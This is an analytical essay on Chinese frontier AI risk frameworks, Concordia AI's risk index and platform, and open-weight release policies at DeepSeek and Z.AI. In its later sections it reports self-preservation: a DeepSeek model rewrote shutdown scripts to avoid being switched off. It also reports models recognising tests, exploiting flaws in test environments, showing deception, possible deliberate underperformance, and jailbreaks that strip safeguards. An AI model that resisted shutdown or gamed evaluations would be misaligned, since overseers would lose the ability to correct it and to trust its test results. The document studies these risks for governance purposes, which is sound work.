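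If a successor crossed the yellow line, DeepSeek would have to add safeguards such as screening requests and checking who its users are. If a later model crossed the red line, DeepSeek would have to stop developing or deploying it. But the yellow-zone safeguards only work while the developer runs the model itself, because DeepSeek can't screen requests to copies that people have downloaded.

The persuasion results show that this problem already existed in 2025. "Most" of 18 models means at least ten, and only five of the 18 were closed. So if the lab ran the persuasion tests on all 18, at least five open-weight models were in a zone that called for controlled deployment, though their developers had already given up control over deployment.

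The finding that no model crossed a red line is weaker than it sounds. The lab tested Claude Sonnet 4 but not the larger Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. The lab also tested none of its own models. Some of the results were bad by the standard of the 45-degree law, because safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models.

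### What changed in the later versions

The February 2026 update of the technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five of the seven areas. Shanghai AI Lab made the cyber scenarios more complex and tested how well newly released models persuade one another. It also studied "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tried ways to reduce the risks it found. The update does not cover biological and chemical risks, although the lab had concluded in 2025 that they needed a more in-depth assessment.

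Framework 2.0 followed in July 2026. It sets red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Version 1.0 treated deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research as separate areas, though all three fit under loss of control. Version 2.0 no longer lists collusion as a separate area.

The biggest change is in the November companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, in which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt version 2.0 to models that anyone can download. They argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can withdraw it. They also say developers should test both the model as released and what an attacker could get out of it after modifying it.

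This caution is well founded. Some developers use "unlearning" techniques to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Tse and colleagues cite research that defeated leading versions of these techniques by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, because attackers can't recover something the model never learned. But they can still supply the missing information themselves, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool.

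The rules for each zone change as well. A developer can release a green-zone model with full weights. It should release a yellow-zone model in stages, limit it to approved users or offer it through a paid connection while it considers whether to publish the weights. A red-zone model stays unreleased until a new evaluation. If a developer discovers only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on hosting platforms and others to limit the damage.

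The companion leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. This seems too quick, since the companion also stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model, which would make a runaway model harder to stop. The companion says the risk will be added if evidence appears, but by then the weights would already be public.

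### Where training compute comes in

Training compute plays almost no part in this. Shanghai AI Lab chose its 18 models for a mix of sizes, versions, reasoning abilities, and open and closed access. It measured size in parameters and had to leave the parameter count blank for all five closed models. An outside tester would have the same trouble applying a compute threshold, unless the law required developers to report their training compute.

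The companion covers open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities "approach or match the current frontier". A developer should test a model again after a material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or how it is released. The list does not include more compute, although a longer training run on more text would probably count as a change in training data.

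Model size matters in the framework only at the planning stage. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models grow. They want developers to consider that gap when deciding how large a model to train, but they don't set a size at which this becomes necessary.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. Compute determined when a model had to be tested, not whether it was dangerous. The companion instead relies on the developer to recognise a "material" change, a judgement that a company in a hurry can easily get wrong. Requiring new tests after a fixed increase in compute would be a useful backstop. This is an inference from the companion, which does not propose it.

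### Could it become law?

The capability thresholds would need a lot of work before a regulator could enforce them. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that weighs the deployment environment, threat source and capability against society's resilience (its ability to withstand the harm and recover). The same model could therefore be below the threshold in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and above it in one that does not. This is sensible risk analysis, but a model released with open weights reaches both countries on the same day. The companion also doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds for open-weight models should be.

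Vague thresholds are common elsewhere too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that some discretion may be practical when the science is uncertain.

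The yellow line is a strength compared with company frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), those frameworks differ in how much of a buffer they leave between their tests and their thresholds. An early-warning line forces a developer to act before its model reaches the red line, which matters because tests can miss things. A model that deliberately does badly on a cyber test would get an undeserved green rating, and Shanghai AI Lab found signs of deception in some reasoning models.

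Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, even if each release looks acceptable when judged on its own. For example, if 20 releases each had an independent 1% chance of leading to a serious incident, the chance of at least one would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

Under the framework, the developer decides whether its own model has crossed a line. Tse and colleagues want third-party audits for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, but give no outside body the power to overrule a company. In the 2025 technical report, Shanghai AI Lab came closer to a regulator's role by rating other companies' models with a common method, but it couldn't make those companies act on the ratings.

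California's SB 53 offers one way to give such a system legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. A Chinese regulator could likewise require companies to adopt the Shanghai framework and punish them for ignoring it. Stelling and colleagues point out that California law still leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Thresholds that depend on holistic judgement would add to that uncertainty.

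### Have Chinese developers adopted it?

Adoption by companies has been slow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind, including one from South Korea and one from the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. Shanghai AI Lab's framework is mostly guidance for other companies, which may be why it isn't on the list. A Tsinghua University web page credits the 2025 technical report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but doesn't name any.

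Chinese companies have been more willing to sign general promises. By July 2025, 22 had signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under CAICT, the state think tank that tests models. Concordia AI noted that the commitments did not define the frontier risks they mentioned and that companies' disclosures were fairly generic. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the separate commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The article still considers the Shanghai framework and tests a significant step forward, with methods closer to those of British and American evaluators. China Media Project warned that summer against concluding from such similarities that China and the West now share a view of AI safety. Similar test methods show only that researchers agree on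 how to look for danger.

Z.AI comes closest to adopting the framework. In August 2026 it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and Z.AI released the weights last. A Concordia AI researcher, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Three months later Concordia AI and Z.AI published the companion, which uses GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

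So Z.AI, which helped write the companion, has followed its advice on staged release at least once. But the companion only makes recommendations and doesn't commit Z.AI to using it for future models. It also doesn't state which zone GLM-5.3 was in. Concordia AI is also praising the conduct of its own co-author.

Anthropic was much less impressed, arguing in October that the model posed a major cyberattack risk, largely because anyone could download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The companion's partial reply is that defenders can also run open-weight models on their own systems and adapt them to find and fix flaws. The staged release gave some of those defenders a head start, but it ended with the weights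 being made public, and Z.AI's filters and monitoring don't apply to downloaded copies.

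## The platform that tracks frontier model risks

Under the framework, each developer judges whether its own model has crossed a yellow or red line. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, instead runs the same tests on many companies' models and publishes the scores. It was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Two official newspapers, *People's Daily* and one owned by the state news agency Xinhua, soon covered it, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

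Concordia AI built the platform because developers' own safety results follow no common standard and nobody verifies them. Outsiders sometimes test a single model, but a one-off test can't show whether risks are rising.

### How the Risk Index works

The platform began with models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, both based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

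Capability benchmarks measure what a model could do for an attacker. WMDP-Cyber tests knowledge of cyberattacks, and BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find what went wrong in a biology lab protocol. Safety benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. StrongReject, for example, uses 31 methods of "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

The platform also uses MASK, a test of honesty, to assess the risk of loss of control, because refusals provide little evidence about that risk. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

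The Risk Index combines the two scores. It goes up with capability and down with safety. A simple version, with both scores out of 100, would be:

Risk Index = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

This formula and the scores below are simplified illustrations, not Concordia AI's exact method. Suppose model A is very capable and well safeguarded, scoring 80 for capability and 90 for safety. Model B is less capable and poorly safeguarded, scoring 50 for capability and 30 for safety.

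- Model A: 80 × (1 − 0.90) = 8
- Model B: 50 × (1 − 0.30) = 35

Model B's index is more than four times as high as model A's, although model A contains far more knowledge about building weapons. That ranking is reasonable if both developers run their models on their own servers, because an ordinary user gets more dangerous help from B, but it is much less reasonable if someone steals model A or finds a reliable jailbreak for it.

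### The first results

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found record risk in all four areas. Over a year, the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control.

These figures are running records, so they never fall, and one careless developer can raise them even while most others improve. Results varied a lot between model families. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every area. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell in the three misuse areas. The index rose sharply for Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biological risks.

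In the results behind the index, the best score on WMDP-Cyber rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, and the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting biology protocols. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful biology questions in a test called SOSBench, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. They also made up most of what Concordia AI calls the "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. If models A and B were the only two models, both would be on it, since A is more capable and B is less safe. The frontier therefore doesn't show which of them deserves a regulator's attention first. The index ranks them,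 but its ranking depends on an assumption about how much extra safety offsets a given increase in capability.

### Better safeguards, then a sudden jump

*Frontier AI Risk Trends Are Splitting Apart*, Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, was published on May 29. It found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One likely reason is that a developer can reduce misuse fairly directly, by training a model to refuse harmful requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Loss of control depends on what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, and a filter may not detect that behavior.

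Version 2.0 of the platform followed on July 19 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It added harmful manipulation as a fifth area and covered more than 80 models from 16 companies, according to Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). Concordia AI also runs a database of more than 200 benchmarks for these risks.

On August 12, Concordia AI announced that "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". That is far more than the 17% to 50% of the first report. The announcement came within a month of the new version, which raises the question of how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the method.

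A model's index can rise sharply even if only its safety score changes. If model A's safety score fell from 90 to 70, its index would triple from 8 to 24. Harder safety tests could cause such a rise even if the model itself hadn't changed. When Concordia AI later attacked a DeepSeek model with jailbreaks that adapted to its answers, the model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points. A 40-point fall would raise model A's index from 8 to 40.

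Some of the rise is probably real, since models were getting much better at hacking in 2026 and Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 that same month because of the risk of misuse. Running the new tests on old models would show how much of the rise comes from the change in method. If last year's models also score several times higher than before, the method explains much of the jump. The headline's "key threshold" has no legal force, and crossing it doesn't oblige a developer to do anything.

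### Could the index trigger legal duties?

Concordia AI has presented the platform mainly as a source of evidence. At launch, it argued that policymakers, researchers and developers needed systematic data, but it didn't propose tying a legal duty to a score. Xinhua reported that Tse described three steps at the July conference, which were seeing risks clearly, then preventing them systematically, then coordinating rules. The platform belongs to the first step. Concordia AI also released a draft report at the conference on emergency responses to frontier AI risks.

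A regulator who wanted to use the platform would do better to start from the capability score than from the Risk Index. Because safeguards lower the index, a law that relied on it could exempt the most capable models in the world as long as they refused enough harmful requests. The GPT and Claude families, with their consistently low indices, might have no duty to report incidents or protect their weights from thieves. A law could instead use capability to decide who has duties and the safety score to check whether they are meeting them. (This division is an inference from how the index works, not a proposal by Concordia AI.)

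Even the capability score would be hard to write into law, because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Two of the cyber tests were close to their limit in 2025, with top scores around 90. Once most new models score near 100, a threshold of 90 covers nearly all of them and can't distinguish models that are good at hacking from those that are excellent at it. Regulators would have to introduce harder tests, and a score of 60 on a new test would not mean the same as 60 on the old one. They would need the power to update the tests without a new law each time.

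Published questions can also leak into training data, so that a model scores well because it has seen the answers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a similar project by an American security company, keeps its test items private for this reason, but lists each model's results on each benchmark. Private tests are harder to cheat on, but a company facing legal duties because of its results on one would want to see the questions, and a court might agree that it should.

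Another problem is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen points out that when a safety argument relies on a model being unable to do something, gaps in elicitation may lead to underestimating the model. For example, if a model refuses a hacking exercise, a careless tester may record that it can't hack. The safeguard then counts twice, as low capability and as high safety, and someone who later removes it gets the capability that the test missed.

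For its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a separate and more detailed study of one model, Concordia AI checked the test logs for such refusals and for signs that the model had seen the questions before. It also reported two limits on its results. The model often recognised that it was being tested, especially on two loss-of-control benchmarks, and Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting those scores. The model also tended to look for shortcuts, such as searching for the answer or exploiting flaws in the test environment, although it found few exact ones.

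A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might act out what looks like a fictional scenario, so the test could understate or overstate the risk. This matters most for loss of control, the area where the platform found no progress and where a legal threshold would depend most on the model's natural behaviour.

An outside monitor also can't test a model it can't access. Concordia AI studied the DeepSeek model as a "black box", sending it requests through a paid connection without seeing inside it. A monitor that works this way has to wait until the developer offers access, usually at release. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a paper by the UK's AI Security Institute, risks are now emerging earlier, during development. China's filing rules also miss risks during development, and better benchmarks wouldn't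 fix this. A law would have to give testers access to unreleased models, perhaps once training compute passed a set amount.

An evaluator's independence would matter more if scores had legal consequences. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the November assessment. Concordia AI agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These are sensible protections, and some of the findings were unflattering. But a developer that chooses and pays its tester can choose a more lenient one next time, a familiar problem with credit-rating agencies. The European AI Office is also working on this, and in 2026 it picked Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

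### Why open-weight models can look safer than they are

The first report found that open-weight and closed models were broadly similar in both capability and safety, except that open-weight models scored notably lower on biological risks. This similarity is misleading because refusal tests measure the model as its developer released it, and users can modify an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of "uncensored" versions of such models are already available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

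One way to allow for this is to add a factor, k, for how much of the safety score survives in practice:

Risk Index = capability × (1 − k × safety ÷ 100)

If all the safeguards hold, k is 1. If users can remove them all, k is 0 and the index equals the capability score. The two imaginary models then compare as follows:

| Share of safeguards that survives (k) | Model A: capable, well safeguarded | Model B: less capable, poorly safeguarded |
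|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 42.5 |
| 0 | 80 | 50 |

B looks more dangerous than A when k is above about 0.53, and less dangerous when k is below that. k might be fairly high for a hosted model, but it should be close to zero for an open-weight one if the threat is a skilled attacker. An index that uses the same k for both will understate the risk of a capable open-weight model, and the better the model's safeguards looked at release, the bigger the error will be.

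Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor and with models from Z.AI, Moonshot and OpenAI. The guardrails raised the model's resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. The model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12% with them. These shutdown figures need particular care because the benchmark was one of those the model often recognised as a test.

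Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Concordia AI warned that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in deployment, and it called for robust safeguards and continued adversarial testing of open-weight models. This is sound advice for developers, but safeguards on an open-weight model are robust only if they still work after someone downloads it.

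Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model it delayed in July 2025, OpenAI ran the kind of modified-model test that the companion framework now recommends. According to the Centre for Future Generations, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss posed no greater danger than other existing models, and released it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared, as OpenAI had assumed in its test.

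### When should a Chinese developer release its weights?

Gabriel Wagner's September 2026 essay for Concordia AI, *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*, examined how China weighs the risks and benefits of doing so. Beijing's position was still unsettled. In a July speech, President Xi had called for both encouraging open source and ensuring security and controllability, and Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China had yet to decide how to balance the two. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a tiered system emerging in which developers would release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

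DeepSeek then set its own conditions. On December 3, about a week after Concordia AI's assessment, it published a risk policy that refers to the red-line categories in the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Because the policy applies to future models, it is a firmer commitment than Z.AI's single staged release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

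- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse it against the red lines, reduce the risks, test it without guardrails, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee.
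- **L3:** the model matches or beats the leading closed models in any area. DeepSeek can release the weights only if the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee must again approve.

These are capability thresholds, but mostly relative ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, describes comparison with already tested models as a common way to infer a new model's risk. The reasoning is that if criminals can already download a model that is equally good at hacking, another one adds little risk. As with the top-ten rule in the export controls, the weakness is that a model at L3 today could drop to L1 in a year without becoming any less dangerous. If every developer used DeepSeek's rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The fixed part of the policy, the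 analysis against red lines, applies only from L2 upward.

Based on Concordia AI's results, V4 Pro 0813 would probably count as L1 in every area, since it trailed the best open-weight models throughout. Its tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts wouldn't change that, because the levels compare models' capabilities rather than their tendencies. DeepSeek plans to test every model without guardrails before releasing its weights, so it should at least see such behaviour. But its policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses for L3 models, so outsiders may be unable to check the most important decisions.
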